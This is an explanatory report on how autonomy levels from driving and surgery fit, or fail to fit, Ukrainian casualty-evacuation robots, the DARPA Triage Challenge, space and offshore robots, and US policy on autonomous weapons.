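The "golden hour" is the period in which treatment is most likely to save a badly injured person. In Ukraine, drones monitor the roads and attack vehicles sent for the wounded, so most of the wounded can no longer be treated in that time. Kostiantyn Humeniuk, the chief surgeon of Ukraine's medical forces, told Euromaidan Press (*The death of the golden hour*, 2025) that evacuation by armored vehicle was practically impossible. Three wounded soldiers waited more than a month near the front before robots evacuated them.

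Ground robots are smaller and quieter than ambulances, and they put no driver or medic at risk. Ukraine's defense minister said the country's robots carried out more than 9,000 missions in March 2026, according to Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026). Most of these were probably not rescues, since an army officer had said in 2025 that deliveries and evacuations together made up 47 percent of missions. Antena 3's *„Un eveniment istoric”. Ucraina a reușit o premieră mondială* reports that one army corps' robots evacuated more than 600 wounded soldiers in their first year.

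Accounts of individual rescues show how much people still do. The table includes one case from Defense News and others from UA.News' *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier*, Dagens' *Ukrainian troops risk their lives to recover disabled battlefield robots* and IBTimes UK's *Ukraine Makes Battlefield History With World's First Drone Airlift of Wounded Soldier*.

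| Rescue | What people did | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian aged 77, near Lyman, April 2026 | A robot unit ran the rescue, with a drone watching from above | The robot caught up with her after she had walked for hours, and carried her out | Defense News |
| Soldier, Kharkiv region, October 2026 | An operator and a navigator guided the robot | It got stuck in mud in an open field, and a second robot pulled it free; the trip took more than six hours | UA.News |
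| Soldier and a Russian prisoner, near Kostyantynivka, 2026 | Operators sent a robot with supplies | An attack damaged its wheel, and a second robot and a team of people finished the rescue | Dagens |
| Two soldiers, Pokrovsk sector | Operators steered around mud and possible mines | The robot took the soldiers to an armored vehicle; the operation took about seven hours | Dagens |
| Soldier carried by an aerial drone, October 2026 | A pilot from his own brigade flew the drone | It covered 62 kilometers in about 75 minutes | IBTimes UK |

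In the Kharkiv and Kostyantynivka cases, the first robot failed while the patient was still in danger. Stopping and waiting for help would have left the patient exposed, so the crews sent another machine, and near Kostyantynivka they also sent people.

The patient may also have to help with the evacuation. The soldier who left by air had spent almost 500 days at a position that drones and mines made unreachable even for a ground robot. One drone brought him a harness and a second arrived with a winch. He then fastened himself in, following instructions from comrades in contact with him, which an unconscious man could not have done. The drone's manufacturer described such flights as a last resort.

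In another case, drone pilots helped a wounded soldier move by himself. *Evacuation of wounded using ground-based robotic complex*, from the Ukrainian site Censor.NET, retells a New York Times story about a soldier with a shattered leg who was crawling between the two armies at night. One pilot spotted him with a thermal camera and recorded a message. Another played it through a loudspeaker on a second drone, telling him to crawl toward that drone's light.

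Nobody can treat the patient during these journeys. *Unmanned aerial vehicles and pre-hospital emergency medicine*, a 2024 review, cites research suggesting that many military casualties do not need critical treatment on the way, so moving them unaccompanied may be acceptable. But the seven-hour evacuation was long enough for a stable patient to get much worse.

It is also unclear how often these rescues fail. Military units have good reason to publicize their successes. One special operations unit said that its robots rescued 45 troops and traveled 4,258 kilometers in the summer of 2026, but LondonLovesBusiness' *The machines taking the bullets* notes that the unit did not disclose how many vehicles or journeys this took. Soldiers sometimes risk their lives to recover broken robots, which offsets part of the benefit. The robots have clearly saved people whom no ambulance could reach, but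 the published figures do not show how likely a wounded soldier is to be rescued.

### Robots that help medics

The robots in Ukraine carry the wounded but do not diagnose them. In the DARPA Triage Challenge, which ended in November 2026, robots had to diagnose casualties without touching them. Triage means deciding whom to treat first when there are more casualties than medics can handle.

DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) did not assign the robots a single level of autonomy. They divided the work as follows:

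| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Finding casualties, assessing injuries and setting priorities | Software, with no help from the team |
| Moving the drones and ground robots | Software, or a team member by remote control |
| Treating casualties | Medics |

Team members could not mark a casualty on an image or confirm the software's assessment. They could steer the robots, but in the rounds with medics a team earned 15 bonus points if its robots operated autonomously at least 60 percent of the time. Officials counted any time an operator spent inside a marked zone around the controls as manual control, with a minimum of one second per visit. Watching intently from outside the zone would not count, so the measure shows how long operators could leave the controls but not whether the robots still needed watching.

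The final took place near College Station, Texas, at a training center called Disaster City. About 500 volunteers with fake wounds played the casualties of a tornado, a night attack on a military base and other disasters. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous, Send in…* (Tucker, 2026) describes a rehearsal in which machines from RoboScout, the University of Maryland's team, searched a staged highway pileup for ten minutes before two medics went in. Colored pins on the medics' tablets showed where the casualties were and how urgently they needed help. The medics then decided which casualties each of them would go to.

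RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize with drones and three four-legged robots. According to Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026), the team and its medics found every casualty, while medics working without machines found about half. The team used manual control for almost 40 percent of each run, just under the limit for the bonus. RoboScout seems to have planned around that limit, so the figure is weak evidence of how much manual control the job needed.

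TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* reports that nothing worked for the winning team, RoboScout, on the first day, and that the team retrained its software overnight. RoboScout came second in the semifinals. In the final, its medics stopped treating people five minutes before the end to review their priorities, and caught three cases of hidden internal bleeding.

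RoboScout won overall, but the DARPA results show that it won only the test for measuring pulse and breathing. The runner-up, DART, won the tests for finding casualties, for rapid triage and for assessing injuries, and would probably have won a comparison of the two teams' software alone. DART used only drones, which were very fast but could assess each casualty just once. RoboScout's machines kept working after the medics arrived and went back to check on patients, whose condition could change.

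Medics with robots did better at the event than medics without them. *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…* (Herschbach, 2026) reports that DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said the event had "decisively proven" the superiority of human-machine teams. The evidence doesn't support a claim that broad, because no machine tried to treat casualties alone. The medics with robots also benefited from a search that began before they arrived, although this is a real advantage of sending machines first.

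Actors playing patients could not fake an abnormal pulse, so DARPA tested the measurements on people riding exercise bikes and endurance athletes with slow heartbeats. The rules listed smoke, darkness, rubble and moving people among the difficulties, but not jamming, which has been very important in Ukraine.

Jeremy Pamplin, the doctor who ran the program for DARPA, said the software still needed testing on real patients. The next step after testing would be robots that physically help people. Pamplin warned that such a robot would need an exact diagnosis before moving someone, because moving an injured person the wrong way can kill them.

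## Why the driving and medical scales do not transfer

The driving and surgical scales can be short because so much on a road or in an operating room is already settled. A car has lane markings and a shoulder to stop on, and a surgical robot has a surgeon beside it. The levels work as descriptions only if seven assumptions hold:

1. Engineers can list the operating conditions in advance.
2. Stopping is safe.
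3. The machine can reach a competent human in time.
4. The task is fixed, and somebody else sets its goals.
5. The human and the machine keep the same roles while a feature is on.
6. No opponent chooses when and how the machine fails.
7. A licensed person or an approved manufacturer answers for the result.

Some levels do not depend on all seven. For example, Yang's surgical levels have no operational design domain, and a Level 4 car does not need a human to take over.

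### Conditions known in advance

A carmaker can describe a feature's operational design domain in a few lines because road builders and lawmakers have already limited what the car will encounter. The car can also check its speed, its location and the type of road, so it can usually detect when it is about to leave the domain. In an operating room, the staff control the lighting, the equipment and the patient's position, and scans show much of the anatomy beforehand.

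Nobody can write such a list of operating conditions for a shelled field. The ALFUS group found that listing soil types helps little because rain changes them. Listing "jamming" also means little without the jammer's power, frequency and location, which the enemy will not disclose. If the engineer excludes jamming, the mission may be outside the domain before it starts.

Spacecraft are also harder to test. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, point out that engineers cannot fully reproduce the radiation, gravity and dust of space on Earth, and that a mistake during a test in orbit could start a chain of collisions. A developer may therefore have a precise list of the conditions a spacecraft must handle but little evidence that it can handle them.

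SAE International allows a car to operate outside its domain for a while during the fallback. This is reasonable on a road, where a safe place to stop is usually close by. A robot that ends up in a minefield might be outside its domain for the entire trip back.

### Stopping and calling for help

Under the SAE International definition, a minimal risk condition is meant to reduce the risk of a crash. That suits a car because the main danger is hitting something, and a stopped car can usually wait for a tow truck. Surgeons can often pause too, while the rest of the team keeps the patient stable.

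Near a front line, a vehicle that stops becomes an easier target. In space, whether stopping is safe depends on the stage of the mission. Hobbs and colleagues describe spacecraft that respond to an internal fault by protecting themselves while they contact Earth for guidance, which is much like a minimal risk condition. But a lander that has started its descent cannot stop and wait for guidance.

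A Level 3 car has someone in the driver's seat who can take over, and a surgical robot usually has a surgeon in the room, but most uncrewed military vehicles depend on a radio link. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this their critical weakness, because jamming, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut the link. Operating the vehicle may also take a whole team. CSIS counts three to six people for a strike by one small drone, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

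The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes autonomous weapons as potentially useful where communications are poor or absent, which is also where a machine is least able to contact a human.

From Level 3 up, the driving scale relies on either a person taking over or the vehicle stopping safely. It does not describe what the vehicle should do when neither is possible.

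### Fixed tasks and steady roles

A taxi passenger chooses the destination and seldom changes it, so the driving levels can leave that choice out. A patient and surgeon also agree on the operation beforehand, although the surgeon may have to change the plan if they find something unexpected.

A mission's goals can change while the machine is out of contact. A vehicle that has gone to fetch one wounded soldier may find two, or its destination may come under attack. The vehicle must then either follow orders that no longer fit or choose a new goal, and the driving levels do not cover that choice.

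The roles of operator and machine can also change during a mission. A scale of levels can accommodate a single planned handover without much difficulty, such as when software takes over a Ukrainian drone near its target, since a car's driver also turns features on and off during a trip. Assigning a level is much harder when the radio link fails and returns every minute, because the operator's role changes each time.

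### Failures that an enemy chooses

SAE International defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Engineers can estimate how often malfunctions happen and add backups. If two independent sensors each fail on one trip in 1,000, both should fail on about one trip in a million. That estimate does not hold if an enemy jams both sensors together, because their failures are then no longer independent.

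Deception may not trigger a vehicle's fallback, which begins after a failure or when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. A vehicle that follows a false satellite signal is not malfunctioning in SAE's sense, because its equipment is working as designed on bad information. Its software may also calculate that it is still inside the domain, in which case the vehicle would continue in the wrong direction.

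The U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines failure more broadly. It counts jamming, decoys and spoofing (sending false signals) as causes of failure, along with software errors and human mistakes. It also requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt.

People sometimes interfere with cars and hospital equipment. But on most car trips, nobody is studying the car's weaknesses in order to destroy it, so a carmaker can treat sabotage as an exception.

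### Who answers for the result

A car or surgical robot usually has a licensed driver or surgeon, an identifiable manufacturer and a record of what regulators approved before anyone uses it. Courts therefore know which parties and records to examine, though they may disagree about how to divide the blame.

Responsibility for a military robot may be spread among the commander who sent it, the operator, the unit that modified it and the company that supplied the software. The software may also have changed since its last review. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) explain that testing an AI model can take longer than producing the next version, and that a small change in the training data can alter the model's behavior in ways that are hard to identify. They suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies so that the final review does not start from nothing.

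Soldiers and commanders are still responsible for the weapons they use. But their responsibility comes from military orders and the law of war, so nobody could work out from a weapon's autonomy level who was to blame.

### Five kilometers with a casualty

In a hypothetical mission, an uncrewed vehicle carries a wounded soldier five kilometers to an ambulance at 10 kilometers per hour. An operator works from a shelter, and a monitor records the soldier's pulse and breathing. The enemy sometimes jams the radio link.

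The table gives a level for each part of the journey. These levels are based on the assumptions that the driving definitions apply off the road and that moving a patient counts as a medical task on Yang's scale.

| Distance | What happens | Driving level | Surgical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 km | The operator steers using the vehicle's cameras | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 2 km | The vehicle proposes two routes; the operator picks one and watches the vehicle drive | 2 | 3 |
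| 2 to 3.5 km | Jamming cuts the link for 40 seconds of every minute; the vehicle keeps driving | 2, 3 or 4 | 3 with the link, none without it |
| 3.5 to 4 km | The link is down, a crater blocks the route and an enemy drone is overhead | 4 or none | 4 or none |
| 4 to 5 km | The operator steers, and the software brakes if the vehicle is about to hit something | 0 | 1 |

The first stretch is easy to classify. On the second, the scales already measure different things. Proposing routes raises the vehicle's level on the surgical scale, because a Level 3 surgical robot generates plans for a person to choose from, but not on the driving scale, because choosing a route is not part of the driving task.

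The driving and medical scales treat similar safety functions differently. Momentary braking does not raise a vehicle's level on the driving scale, but it resembles the mechanical guidance that counts as Level 1 on Yang's medical scale.

The jammed stretch takes nine minutes, and the operator is in contact for three of them. If the manufacturer intended the operator to supervise all the time, the feature is Level 2, even though nobody can supervise it for the other six minutes. If the operator only has to respond to requests, it is Level 3. If the vehicle can always stop safely by itself, it is Level 4. Someone watching the vehicle drive could not tell which level applies.

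Level 3 would be a poor choice here. If the vehicle requests a takeover at a random moment, there is only a one-in-six chance that the request gets through immediately and the link then lasts another ten seconds, the normal notice for Level 3 cars. Even 20 seconds of contact might not be enough for the operator to regain steady control. The enemy may also see the vehicle hesitate and start jamming at that moment.

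The vehicle could stop at the crater without hitting anything. Stopping reduces the risk of a crash, so it could count as a minimal risk condition and make the vehicle Level 4, even though the drone might then kill the soldier. If the designers decide that stopping there is unacceptable, the vehicle has no safe state to reach and no one it can ask to take over, so it fits neither Level 4 nor Level 3.

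The surgical scale does not fit this vehicle either. Suppose the soldier's pulse is weakening, and the vehicle has to choose between a short, rough detour and a longer, smoother one. The short route could save the soldier by saving time, but its jolting could make the bleeding worse. This is partly a medical decision, which suggests Level 4, but a Level 4 robot works under a doctor's supervision and no doctor is in contact. Level 5 does not fit because it is for a robot that performs an entire operation, and this vehicle cannot apply a bandage.

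Yang's scale was written for robots that treat patients or replace limbs, so part of this difficulty comes from applying it to transport. The driving scale should fit better, because the vehicle is driving. But someone could defend several different driving levels for the trip, and the soldier could not tell from any of them whether the vehicle will stop under the drone.

### Is this fair to the scales?

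SAE J3016 covers only motor vehicles on roads and other places open to the public, so the fault lies with people who use its levels elsewhere, not with the standard. However, its assumptions can also fail within that scope. A public road under drone attack is covered, yet stopping there can be as dangerous as stopping in a field. Most of the seven assumptions also hold in some places outside the scope, such as a fenced depot that is closed to the public and not under attack.

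Planners can divide a mission into segments, each with its own level, like a car trip that combines several features, if the operator knows when each segment begins. This works for the casualty vehicle's first two stretches and its last one. The jammed stretch would produce 18 segments in nine minutes, and the enemy would decide where most of them start and end. A commander needs to know beforehand what the vehicle will do when the link drops, so it wouldn't be enough for an analyst to label the segments afterward.

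Roads and operating rooms are also less orderly than the assumptions suggest, so the difference between a road and a battlefield is one of degree. Uber's test car encountered a woman crossing outside a crosswalk, and a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's cars waiting for answers from remote staff. Stopping in the middle of an operation can also harm the patient, for example if the surgeon has cut the bowel but not yet rejoined it.

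A taxi company can suspend its service during a power cut, and a surgeon can continue by hand if a robot stops. An army cannot postpone every rescue until the jamming ends, so its casualty vehicles must routinely work in conditions that a taxi company would treat as exceptional.

Haidegger requires a Level 4 surgical robot to be able to finish its task without a human response. That suits a casualty vehicle better than a requirement to be able to stop, but it is much harder to meet, since even an excellent vehicle might be unable to get past a crater.

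### Cybersecurity, offshore wind and space

Engineers in other fields have kept numbered levels but changed what the numbers describe. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) classifies software that looks for weaknesses in computer networks by attacking them. Its scale runs from 0 to 5, like the one for cars, although the paper credits robotics in general. It marks four functions separately: planning, scanning, exploiting a weakness and mitigating it. Its Level 0 means working without any tools, which the paper considers impossible in practice, whereas a Level 0 car is an ordinary car.

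They also group the levels by whether the AI serves its user as a tool (Levels 0 to 2), a partner (Levels 2 to 4) or an agent (Levels 4 and 5). Because the groups overlap, Level 2 software could be a tool or a partner, and you can't tell from the number alone who makes the decisions. The separate functions are more informative because they show which jobs the software does, but they don't show how well it does them against a defender who has noticed the attack. Some of the team work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, and the team puts CAI in the highest group, so a buyer should want independent tests.

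For offshore wind farms, a robot's condition matters as much as its design. Operators want robots to inspect and repair turbines far out at sea, partly to keep people away from dangerous weather. Mitchell, Blanche and colleagues (2021), in *A Review*, warn of the misconception that robots come certified as safe for their first use, and add that no framework ensures they stay safe throughout their working lives. They want robots to assess their own reliability with quantitative methods. Self-assessment addresses a gap in autonomy levels based on design intent, which stay the same even after a year of salt water has damaged a robot's joints.

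Hobbs and colleagues, from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, concluded that levels of autonomy help describe what a space system does but do not show whether it is ready or whether people should trust it. They therefore proposed a scale with two dimensions, readiness and trust. The readiness dimension draws on NASA's nine-step scale of technological maturity, which runs from early research to equipment that has worked on real missions.

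The older readiness scale was designed on the assumption that a human with values and a sense of context would be in control. An autonomous spacecraft takes over some of that human's authority, so the group added trust. Too much trust leads people to rely on a machine in situations it cannot handle, and too little leads them to switch off one that works. One pilot in a study the group cites said that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn a system off.

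To judge how much risk is acceptable, the US military combines the probability of an accident with its severity. A remote chance of a catastrophe rates as "serious", while a frequent but negligible problem rates as "medium". The casualty vehicle's commander would learn more from a rating like this than from an autonomy level. The vehicle might be ready for the first two kilometers but far too risky for the crater, even though its software is the same throughout.

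### Rating each function separately

Hobbs and colleagues describe a set of aircraft levels that, like the Mitchell Institute's proposal for drones, rates parts of a pilot's work separately. The five parts are flying, navigating, communicating, managing the aircraft's systems and making command decisions. Command decisions include some of the decisions that J3016 leaves out.

Applied to the jammed stretch of the casualty vehicle's journey, the five parts might look like this:

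| Function | With the link | Without the link |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and avoiding collisions | Vehicle, with the operator able to take over | Vehicle |
| Finding its position and route | Operator chooses, vehicle follows | Vehicle, inside an area set before departure |
| Communicating | Both | Neither |
| Dealing with faults | Vehicle reports, operator decides | Vehicle follows a fixed rule |
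| Deciding whether to go on, hide or turn back | Operator | Vehicle follows the commander's earlier orders |

This table has no overall number, but it shows that the designers still need a rule for faults, a boundary for the route and orders that cover the most likely emergencies. It also shows that control of several functions shifts whenever the link drops. With the MOSAIC robots, an operator could handle such shifts by changing each robot's level during the mission.

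The table cannot solve every problem, because the commander's orders may not mention a crater with a drone above it, and the people who wrote them may have been wrong about where the enemy was. Coactive design and the Defense Science Board's three views would help the designers look for such gaps, but would take much more work than choosing a level.

### US weapons policy

The US military does not use a ladder of levels to decide which autonomous weapons need special approval. The U.S. Department of Defense sorts weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets:

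| Category | What the operator does | Example | Needs senior approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or a specific group of targets | Missile that homes in on a tank the operator has chosen | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Activates the weapon and can stop it | Weapon that defends a crewed ship against a salvo of missiles | Not for certain defensive uses |
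| Autonomous | Activates the weapon and need do nothing more | Drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them | Yes, with a few exceptions |

Supervised weapons are a type of autonomous weapon. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group of targets, but a model of tank does not, so an operator who sends a drone to destroy any tank of a certain model has not selected the drone's targets.

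Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes also need this approval. This requirement handles shifts in control more cautiously than the driving scale, which gives each feature its own level.

The approval also covers only the conditions that the officials considered. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. These limits resemble a self-driving vehicle's operational design domain, except that they also cover what an enemy is expected to do. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area must end the attack or get more instructions from an operator. This requirement is the nearest equivalent to a minimal risk condition.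 Ending an attack usually protects bystanders, but it may not protect a ship that the weapon was defending.

The policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person can assess the situation, decide to deploy the weapon and then let it operate alone. The service says the policy does not require manual control or a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in each decision to fire. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. But the military's targeting doctrine, revised that April, envisions AI starting actions while people monitor them.

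The categories above come from the 2023 version of the policy, which replaced one from 2012. It is unclear whether the 2023 text is still current. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on September 3, and on September 23 Wood and Hamilton still described the senior review as part of the existing policy.

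A Russian drone strike on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 shows how difficult the categories can be to apply. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cites a New York Times investigation, which found that people directed the drone toward the station and that its software then selected a specific target, believed to be propane tanks. The strike killed three civilians. American policy is a useful test here, although it does not bind Russia. If the operators had chosen the station itself as the target, the software was only choosing where to hit it, and the drone was arguably semi-autonomous. If they had chosen an area for the drone to search, it was autonomous, though the flight could look the same in both cases.

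Just Security complained in July 2026 that people often confuse the categories, and questioned whether the categories are detailed enough for different kinds of targets and new uses of AI. CSIS argues that they should explicitly cover the software that assigns targets to many drones, as well as the drones themselves. CSIS also uses the terms loosely in its own paper, which says that nobody has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, and later that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems".

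Countries have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons either. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries wanted to adopt such rules quickly, but others, including the United States, Israel and Russia, opposed this. The countries gave themselves two more years to develop proposals for rules that may be optional, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

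The U.S. Department of Defense policy excludes unarmed vehicles, so it has no category for the casualty vehicle. If the vehicle carried a gun that shot down attacking drones under an operator's supervision, the policy would cover the gun but exempt it from senior approval, because it would be a supervised weapon defending an uncrewed vehicle against equipment rather than people. But the operator could not stop the gun during the 40 seconds of each minute when the link was down, so officials would have to decide whether it still counted as supervised.
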